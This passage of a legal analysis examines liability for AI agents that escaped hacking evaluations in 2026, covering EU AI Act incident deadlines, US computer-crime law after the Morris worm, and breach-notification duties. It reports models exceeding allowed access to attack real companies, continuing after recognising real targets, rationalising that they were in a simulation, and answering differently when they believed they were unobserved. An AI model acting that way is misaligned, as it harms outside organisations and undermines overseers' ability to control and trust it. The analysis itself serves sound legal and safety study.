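Article 55 does not specify whether "undue delay" is counted from the first strange signal, from confirmation of harm, or from the moment the company learns that its own model was responsible. Under the Code, deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can be enough. The 15 days in Article 73 instead run from awareness of the serious incident, but a provider must report immediately once it has established that a causal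 link is reasonably likely.

The choice makes a difference of more than three weeks in the Hugging Face case. The dates below assume that OpenAI owed a report.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Five-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert about agents in the evaluation | 27 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | 25 July | 4 August |

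If the five-day deadline ran from the first alert, it would have passed before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and the company would have had to report a harm that had not yet happened. Counting from disclosure would be hard on a developer that had no reason to connect someone else's breach with its own tests. Counting from attribution is fairer, but it gives a company more time if it investigates slowly. A regulator could limit that advantage by asking when the company should have suspected its own agents.

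The first alert still matters under Article 55 because the duty to track incidents is separate from the duty to report them. According to Act legal, the Commission reasons that evidence of what led up to an incident is often scattered or lost by the time a company recognises the incident, so providers should collect it beforehand. On this view, OpenAI should have been recording the strange signals in May and June even if it had nothing to report until 20 July.

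If the reporting period starts only when harm is confirmed, it might never have started for DseWiki. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. If the team saw the wiki posts then, it knew immediately who was responsible, because it was watching OpenAI's own agents, and a 15-day period would have ended around 10 June. If OpenAI made the connection later, a report that reached the Commission on 7 September would have been on time only if the company had learned of its agents' role on or after 23 August. That is doubtful, because Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

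The only official guidance on when a provider becomes aware of an incident is a draft for high-risk systems. Article 73 required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came out that autumn, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. It also explains how to assess causation. But the European Commission (2025) says the draft does not cover Article 55 reports, so OpenAI could use it only as an analogy.

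### OpenAI's report to the Commission

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. He added that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI.

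Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* called the timing "the whole question", since the Act requires a report without undue delay. A report sent in June would show that OpenAI told its regulator months before the public found out, while one sent after 4 September would suggest that it acted only because outsiders had published their findings. The confidentiality rule may explain Regnier's silence, although a filing date reveals very little about a company's business.

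When Hennis wrote on 8 September, nobody had said which provision OpenAI had filed under. He argued that the company may not have had to report at all, because the episode did not clearly meet any part of Article 3(49). He offered two reasons why it might have filed anyway. Under the Code, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just announced that its disclosure practices needed to expand, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The second reason holds only if OpenAI filed around 5 September, when it made that announcement.

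On the public facts, Hennis has the stronger argument. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI has seen records that he has not. Those records might show that the posts contained personal data, or that the wiki was linked to the later attack on Hugging Face. If there was such a link, a report on that attack would have to include the wiki in the chain of events it describes.

OpenAI also has a practical reason to call its report voluntary, because a report can be late only if there was a duty to make it. If OpenAI had that duty, the Commission can ask whether it waited too long.

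## The Morris worm and US computer crime law

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had planned. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute. In August 2026, Schneier asked how the Hugging Face intrusion differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out of the lab, and why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI. The main difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test. On the published evidence, this difference in intent is probably enough to defeat a criminal charge.

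### What the court decided about Morris

Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). He designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris feared that other programmers would fake the answer to keep it out. He therefore had it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 at each site.

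At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage and a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and upheld his conviction. It reasoned that the 1984 version of the law had required knowledge for both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress replaced knowledge with intention, which is harder to prove, and required it only for the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

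The ruling makes it easier to convict someone who breaks in and does more harm than expected, but not someone who never meant to break in. The judges relied on a Senate report explaining that Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Morris misjudged how many copies the worm would make once it was spreading, while OpenAI misjudged whether its models could get out at all. If OpenAI's mistake was careless, it is the kind of fault Congress chose to exclude.

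Another part of the judgment is less helpful to OpenAI. Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and argued that he had at most exceeded his permission to use the network. The court held that permission to use some computers gave him no right to enter others. By the same reasoning, the agents' permission to attack the targets in their evaluation gave them no right to enter Hugging Face's servers. The court also noted that Morris had exploited holes in two programs instead of using them for their intended functions. A prosecutor could say the same of the agent that took over a Modal customer's container.

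### The offences and their mental elements

The CFAA protects federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014). The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* contains the current text. These are the offences most relevant to an agent that enters a stranger's system:

| Offence | Mental element for the access | Mental element for the result | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
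|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intention | None stated | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(4): fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | The access must further the fraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code or commands | No access required, but the sending must be knowing | Intention to cause damage | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intention | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
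| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intention | None stated | 1 year |

The listed harms include a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more protected computers. The offence closest to the one Morris committed is now (a)(5)(C). Subsection (a)(2) also makes it a crime to take information from a federal agency by intentional unauthorised access. That could matter because AI companies have disclosed intrusions into government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

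Critics have long attacked the CFAA as too broad. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* cites the case of Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors charged with 13 felonies for downloading academic articles in bulk, although he was entitled to read them. That dispute was about what counts as unauthorised access, and nobody doubted that Swartz had chosen to download the articles. In the OpenAI case, the access was plainly unauthorised, but no human seems to have chosen it.

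### The case against a developer

A prosecutor would argue that OpenAI ran the agents, that their access to Hugging Face's servers counts as the company's access, that the access was intentional, and that damage followed. OpenAI accepts that it ran the agents. The CFAA's definition of "person" includes corporations, so the company can be a defendant.

Damage would also be fairly easy to prove. The CFAA defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file may not qualify, since the owner still has an accurate, usable copy. But the agents also changed a private code repository, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines they compromised. Loss, a separate concept, covers the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, such as hiring forensic specialists. If damage were hard to prove, a prosecutor could charge the company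 under (a)(2), which requires only that the intruder obtained information.

The other two premises are much harder to establish.

### Whose access, and whose intention?

*Morris* gives some support to the premise that when an agent accesses a computer, its operator has accessed it. The court treated the worm's entry into each computer as Morris's own, although he had not picked the computers one by one. An AI agent makes more of its own decisions than a worm does, but a company should not fall outside the statute just because its software is more capable.

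A civil case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, supports the same approach. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that shops for its users. The agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with passwords the customers had supplied, and Amazon says the agent kept doing so after Amazon withdrew permission. A federal court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but the order is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that the court applied ordinary computer access law and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit.

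Perplexity calls Amazon's position an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). The appeals court heard argument in June. Kerr (2026) asks in *AI Agents and the CFAA* whether the AI company has committed a federal hacking crime when a user wants the agent's help and Amazon objects. A ruling for Amazon would strengthen the argument that an agent's access counts as the company's. It would be much less useful for deciding intention, because Perplexity built Comet to visit websites on its users' behalf, whereas nobody at OpenAI sent an agent to Hugging Face.

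A prosecutor might instead rely on the agents' own purpose. Above the Law argues that the models were trying to enter Hugging Face's systems and that the statute concerns purpose, not malice. It cites *The Phantom Agent*, a paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law should understand intent by its function rather than as a fact about a mind. On that approach, an agent's goal-directed conduct could count as intent, and the company behind the agent would be held responsible.

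Under US law, a company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, sometimes even when the employee disobeyed the company's instructions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the accounts of the intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if they said "OpenAI employee" wherever they say "AI agent" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

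The rule that makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work does not apply to AI agents, because they are software. seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor who makes this point with the example of a nightclub. The club is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer, since they pursued the company's goal by means it had forbidden, so OpenAI would probably be responsible if they had been employees.

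An older doctrine, often called innocent agency, also requires a person to have intended the act. Someone who orders a dog to attack is responsible for the attack because the dog is only an instrument and the person intended the attack. The doctrine would let a court treat an AI agent's act as the company's act, but it would not supply an intention that nobody at the company had.

A court could extend the employee rule to AI agents by attributing an agent's intention to the company that uses it, but for now this is a proposal and not established law. A company chooses its agents' tasks and benefits from their work, just as it does with its staff. Without such a rule, it could reduce its exposure to criminal liability by replacing employees with software. But Congress wrote the CFAA's intention requirement for human beings, and courts are reluctant to widen a criminal statute by analogy. Alston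 & Bird found no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

Prosecuting the model itself is even less realistic. According to seldo, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered the idea at length and concluded that it would require enormous legal changes for little benefit.

### Did anyone at OpenAI intend the access?

If the agents' purpose does not count as intent, the prosecutor must show that a person had the intent. OpenAI's limits on the agents' targets and internet access failed, but they are evidence of what the company wanted.

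The prosecutor might reply that OpenAI intended hacking and only the victim's identity was unplanned, but OpenAI had permission to attack the targets it chose. Orin Kerr, a law professor, noted in the *New York University Law Review* that most statutes of this kind require the defendant to know both that they are gaining access and that they lack permission. Intending a permitted break-in therefore does not amount to intending an unauthorized one.

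The Justice Department's policy creates a similar obstacle. Its guidance, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". OpenAI says it did not know that its agents were responsible until the intrusion was over. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring but supports the company's account.

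Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under the current statute. His view fits the statute's text, though he may be more cautious than some prosecutors because he helped write the department's policy against prosecuting security researchers who act in good faith.

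### Why recklessness is not enough

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, see a greater risk of prosecution. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that (a)(5)(B) already contains a recklessness standard. In their view, a company could be consciously disregarding a known risk if it tells a capable model to exploit software, switches off the model's safeguards and leaves a restricted link to the outside.

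This is a reasonable description of recklessness. In May, researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, published the paper that introduced ExploitGym. According to seldo, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that paper's tests, but 90 of them did not count because the model had exploited a weakness other than the assigned one. When the researchers ran the model with its normal filters on, the filters blocked it before it took any action in 88.2 percent of runs, and blocked every attempt to exploit a weakness. OpenAI therefore had published evidence that its models strayed from their assigned method and that its filters stopped them from attacking.

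Above the Law compares the July evaluation to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is not in itself a crime. The comparison works only if the test track is closed, and a prosecutor would argue that the warnings in May and June gave OpenAI good reason to doubt that the evaluation was isolated from live systems.

Even if OpenAI was reckless, that alone would not violate (a)(5)(B). The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and recklessly caused damage as a result. The provision covers an intruder who deliberately enters a hospital's network to read files and recklessly crashes a server, but not a company that took a reckless risk that somebody else's computer would be entered at all. Ballard Spahr quotes the requirement of intentional access but does not explain how OpenAI met it.

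In both cases Ballard Spahr cites, the defendant meant to reach other people's systems, which limits how well the cases apply to an AI system that escapes testing. *Morris* upheld a conviction for a program that spread without further direction from its author, but he had built it to spread to other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car manufacturer sent a remote software update that damaged a vehicle's system. A federal trial court in Georgia held that the claimant had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. The manufacturer had not meant to cause damage, but it had meant to access the car's system. The decision also came at an early stage of a civil case, when a court asks only whether the claim could succeed if the allegations are true.

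*Bowen* could help in a different kind of AI case. If a company sent an agent to update its customers' computers and the agent deleted their files, the access would be intentional and the company could not use the fact that the damage was accidental as a defense. The Hugging Face intrusion did not begin with intentional access.

Ballard Spahr advises companies to record their risk assessments and the names of whoever approved the removal of safeguards, because such records can help rebut an allegation of recklessness. But the records can also help prove recklessness, since a memo that identifies the danger of escape and recommends going ahead shows both that the company considered the risk and that it knew about the danger.

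### Does a second escape change the answer?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. Kajunju thinks that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing". Alston & Bird is more cautious, saying that evidence of ignored warnings or disabled safety controls "could influence" the analysis.

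In its November lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the complaint (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). These are allegations in a civil case, and even if California proves them, foreseeability is mainly a test for negligence. A developer that knows an escape could happen is in a different position from one that knows an escape is happening or wants it to happen.

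Kajunju's argument becomes stronger as an attack becomes more likely. If a company repeated an evaluation knowing that its agents had attacked outsiders every time and that the opening was still there, a jury might well conclude that it intended the next attack. OpenAI's record is more ambiguous, because it believed its repair had solved the problem when it resumed testing in July. Such a mistaken belief can be careless, but it is hard to reconcile with intending to let the agents out.

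Knowledge gained during an incident could matter more than knowledge of earlier ones. If an employee saw an agent inside another organisation's system and deliberately let it continue, the access from that point on would look intentional. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert, but the activity they knew about was inside OpenAI's own network, where it would be hard to argue that the company's access was unauthorised. Investigators would have more reason to ask about the internal team that noticed agents on the internet in late May, particularly which outside systems the team knew about and whether anyone decided to let the activity continue.

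The doctrine of wilful blindness might also help the prosecution. It allows a court to treat a defendant who consciously avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. Alston & Bird thinks it could apply to a company that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents achieve their goals. OpenAI did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during the July test, but a prosecutor would have to show that this was to remain ignorant and not through neglect. Another difficulty is that wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, whereas the offences that best fit the intrusion require intention. Congress deliberately replaced the knowledge requirement in (a)(2) with one of intention in 1986.

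OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would settle these questions. California says in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A federal prosecutor would need much fuller records to prove what particular people knew.

### Can the victims sue under the same statute?

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" sue the violator for compensation or a court order. Claimants usually qualify by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face's spending on outside specialists and rebuilding was probably well above that. A claimant who relies only on financial loss can recover only economic damages. The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

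The owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents entered on other services may find the $5,000 loss threshold harder to meet. The CFAA adds together losses from related attacks on several computers only in proceedings that the federal government brings, so account holders with small losses on different services probably could not combine them. Damage to ten or more computers can aggravate a criminal offence, but section 1030(g) does not let private claimants rely on that factor.

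A larger obstacle is that a civil claim requires a violation of the statute. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the claimant must still prove intentional access. Ballard Spahr suggests that victims might sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. Under the CFAA, those theories are open to the same objection as a prosecution under (a)(5)(B).

Section 1030(g) also bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware, software or firmware. OpenAI could use this against a claimant whose real complaint is that OpenAI built a weak test environment or an unsafe model. The claimant might answer that switching off filters and restarting an evaluation are decisions about operating software, not designing it. The distinction is fair, but it would only get the claimant past the bar, and would not prove intention. The bar applies only to claims under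 section 1030(g), so it does not prevent a negligence claim under state law.

Hugging Face has in any case said that it will not sue. Its decision does not bind the other victims or the Justice Department.

### Executive Order 14409 and the absence of charges

On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" when someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

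Ballard Spahr overstates the order's effect when it says that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue first but cannot remove an element of a crime that Congress has defined. The words "utilizes" and "employing" also suggest somebody who deliberately uses AI to break in. On the civil side, the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against another person. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the instruction to prosecutors as ongoing, with no due date.

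No prosecutor had brought criminal charges over the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents by 13 October, according to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026), and no charge had become public by early December. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, but the public action since then has come from state attorneys general and civil regulators. Alabama opened an investigation in August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California has filed a civil lawsuit, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

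Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. That standard is close to negligence and would remove the need to prove that the developer intended the access. Bailey doubts that such an amendment would help, because computer crime laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Even if Congress passed the bill, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent prosecutors from using it for the events of 2026.

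## Anthropic's three intrusions: shared responsibility and the duty to tell those affected

During hacking tests that the evaluation firm Irregular hosted for Anthropic, Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations. At least two of the organisations learned of this only when Anthropic contacted them. The law has settled rules for a company that discovers a break-in to its own systems, but few for one that discovers its software has broken into someone else's.

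### What Anthropic found

Anthropic began its review of 141,006 evaluation runs on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. According to Anthropic, the prompt in each test wrongly told the model that it was offline and set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

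| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data | No, although it recognised the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, then used credentials from a security company that installed it | No; it maintained that it was in a simulation |
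| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

More than three organisations may have been affected. The malicious package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 live systems ran it, including the security company's scanner. The risk to the owners of the other 14 systems depends on what the package collected there.

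Accounts differ on how many of the three organisations missed the intrusions. In its main narrative, Anthropic says that the two it had reached had not noticed them, and that it was still trying to contact the third. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also gives the number as two. A later passage in Anthropic's post says that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, without excluding the third. The figure of two is more reliable, since Anthropic could hardly know what an organisation it had not reached had noticed.

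In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its July search had missed the relevant records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It said it had notified everyone affected. It also said that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post did not mention any deletion, and a company told only that its data was copied may not check whether any is missing.

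### The same evaluator's other clients

Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. According to Shepparton News, it said that Irregular's mistake had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how Meta authorised tests with reduced safeguards. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a person who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

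In early August, OpenAI disclosed its own incident involving Irregular in a statement that Willison quotes. Its model had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time it recognised a real company.

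Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* argued that the public disclosures all referred to one underlying problem from a single test scenario, and were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic, however, had described three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make them a single incident.

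Woodward's view fits the law better. Each organisation that suffered an intrusion has its own losses and its own possible claim, even if the intrusions had a common cause. Irregular's description could still matter for insurance, because many policies treat losses with one cause as a single event when they apply a limit or an excess.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, instead concludes from the common cause that the episode was mainly a failure to manage a supplier. This explains how the models got online, since Irregular controlled the connection. It does not explain why some of the models, which the developers had trained, stopped when they reached a real company while others carried on.

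### What a contract between developer and evaluator can settle

Responsibility is hard to divide because both companies made decisions that contributed to the harm. Irregular built the environment and gave a fictional company a name that matched a real domain. Its background check failed to catch the match. Anthropic supplied the models without their usual filters, told them they were offline and gave them no boundaries. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic's July review.

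Much depends on what Anthropic and Irregular had promised each other, and the public accounts differ. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). If that is right and Irregular had promised a sealed environment, it probably broke its contract. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. If so, each side may have assumed something the contract did not say, and a claim for breach would be much weaker. Anthropic described the same event as both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration".

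The developers also assigned blame differently. Meta pointed to Irregular, whereas OpenAI did not hold the firm responsible, according to CTech. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A claimant would quote those words, but Anthropic could reply that "as if" describes its attitude to the repairs and is not an admission of fault.

A better contract could have settled most of this in advance, by specifying:

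- who checks that the environment is isolated, and how often
- who tells the model which systems it may attack
- who watches the test and has authority to stop it
- who contacts outsiders if something goes wrong
- who keeps the records and who may see them
- who bears the cost of an accident, and up to what limit.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the first three. Anthropic asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run them offline by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and state the limits in the model's instructions. It also asks testers to monitor each run live and end any that goes out of bounds. Anthropic could enforce these practices if it wrote them into its contracts. The published list has no procedure for notifying organisations attacked by a model.

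An evaluator also needs the time and tools to do what it promises. Irregular said it usually had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security alarms help little in a test where almost everything looks like an attack. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that handling this was essentially Irregular's job. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic has admitted that it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of evaluation records, so it was not checking Irregular's work very closely either.

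### Why the contract does not bind the organisation attacked

A contract binds only the parties to it. Lowenstein Sandler says the organisations in these cases stand "outside the contractual chain". They did not agree to the test, so Anthropic and Irregular could not consent on their behalf, shorten their time to sue or limit their compensation.

Suppose Irregular had agreed to pay for any damage its environment caused, up to $1 million, and an intrusion cost a victim $3 million. The victim could sue Anthropic, Irregular or both for the full $3 million, if it could prove a legal claim against them. The $1 million limit would matter only when Anthropic tried to recover money from Irregular. If Irregular could not pay, Anthropic would bear the loss, not the victim.

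The victim usually could not enforce the contract either. Courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and a testing contract is unlikely to show that intention. The contract could still be useful evidence. A clause requiring someone to verify the isolation before each run would show that both companies had recognised the danger to outsiders.

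Irregular said that the domain its clients' models had attacked lacked several common protections. This may affect how much compensation a court would award the attacked company, but weak security does not make the access authorized. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither Irregular nor its clients answered questions about whether any victims were considering legal action.

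### Breach-notification law puts the duty on the data holder

Breach-notification laws require organisations to tell regulators or individuals when someone gains improper access to personal data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places this duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must normally report to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. A contractor that handles data for the controller must alert it to any breach.

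Every US state has a notification law too. Generally, a business that owns or licenses the data must tell the individuals affected, and a business that only stores the data must tell its owner. California gives businesses 30 days from discovering or being notified of the breach to tell individuals, with some exceptions.

Legislators had good reasons for this arrangement. The data holder knows whose records it has and how to reach those people, whereas the usual intruder is a criminal who will not report the crime. In the Anthropic case, however, the victims did not know about the intrusions, while the company behind the intruder was identifiable and cooperative and had a detailed record of what its models had done.

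A lawyer could try to bring the developer within these laws. If a model copies personal data into the developer's records, the developer holds that data and may become a controller under the GDPR. It would then need a legal basis for keeping the data and might have to tell the individuals that it has their information. But the security failure happened on the victim's system, so the victim would still have the duty to report that breach. In the United States, the lawyer could argue that the developer is storing data it does not own and must alert the owner, but that reading stretches a rule that legislators wrote for contractors.

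Notification laws also cover only some of what the models took. Passwords to a company's servers usually don't identify anyone, so their theft may not trigger a duty to notify, even though it can lead to a much larger breach. The user data that Opus 4.7 downloaded is more likely to be covered. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the destruction of personal data, but most US state laws concern data that somebody has accessed or acquired.

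Negligence law may require a company that has created a danger to warn the people exposed to it. Such a duty would have no fixed deadline, and a victim would normally have to sue after the harm to establish it.

### An intrusion that only the tester knows about

In a hypothetical case, a model under test copies customers' email addresses and passwords from a retailer that trades in both the EU and California. The developer finds the intrusion and sends the retailer its first notice on the same dates as Anthropic did, but nobody there reads it until September.

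| Date in 2026 | Event | Retailer's position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | The model copies the records | Unaware; no deadline is running |
| 24 July | The developer finds the intrusion in its own records | Unaware; no deadline is running |
| 27 July | The developer emails the retailer, but nobody reads the message | Probably still unaware under the GDPR |
| 9 September | The retailer reads the message and confirms the breach | Both periods are now running |
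| 12 September | 72 hours have passed | Report to the EU regulator due |
| 9 October | 30 days have passed | Notice to Californian customers due |

The developer knew about the theft for 47 days before the retailer found out. By then, the passwords had been outside the retailer's control for 142 days, and its customers may have been using the same ones elsewhere. Neither the GDPR nor California's law clearly required the developer to send even the July email.

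California's notice period can run from notification as well as discovery, so a regulator might argue that it began with the unread email on 27 July and ended on 26 August, two weeks before anyone at the retailer knew of the intrusion. The retailer could answer that an unexpected message about an AI break-in looked like a scam. The regulator may also ask why the retailer failed to notice the intrusion for months. The retailer could therefore be penalised for poor security or late notice, even though the developer's model caused the breach.

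Evidence can also disappear during a delay. If the retailer keeps its server logs for 90 days, the logs from 20 April will be gone by the time the developer first emails it on day 98. The retailer then has to rely on the developer's account of what the model took.

### What logs and recorded reasoning can prove

Investigators of an ordinary hack usually have only the victim's records. In these cases, the intruding model's commands, the systems it contacted and its written reasoning were also recorded. Such records are strong evidence of what a model did, and Anthropic used them to identify victims that had not noticed the intrusions.

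A model's statements about what it believed are weak evidence of what it understood. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

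Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted a model from a point in the record and altered the evidence. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and a court would be wary of a human witness whose account changed in this way.

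The experiments with Opus 4.7 may be more useful to a claimant. The model had assumed that the real company was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that a clear statement of the limits, which would have cost almost nothing, might have prevented the most serious intrusion in Anthropic's July account. Whether to state those limits was a human decision, which a court can judge more easily than a model's beliefs. The internal research model stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its developer could not safely have relied on it to stop.

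Anthropic designed and ran all these experiments on its own models, so a court would want independent confirmation. METR has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks. It can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. These terms are broader than those METR accepted at OpenAI.

The rest of the evidence is scattered. The developer has the model's reasoning, the evaluator knows how it set up the environment, and the victim may have server logs. Lowenstein Sandler warned that these parties have different interests in how the record is interpreted. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share model transcripts. A developer and an evaluator could do this by contract, but a victim would still depend on their goodwill or a court order.

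### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

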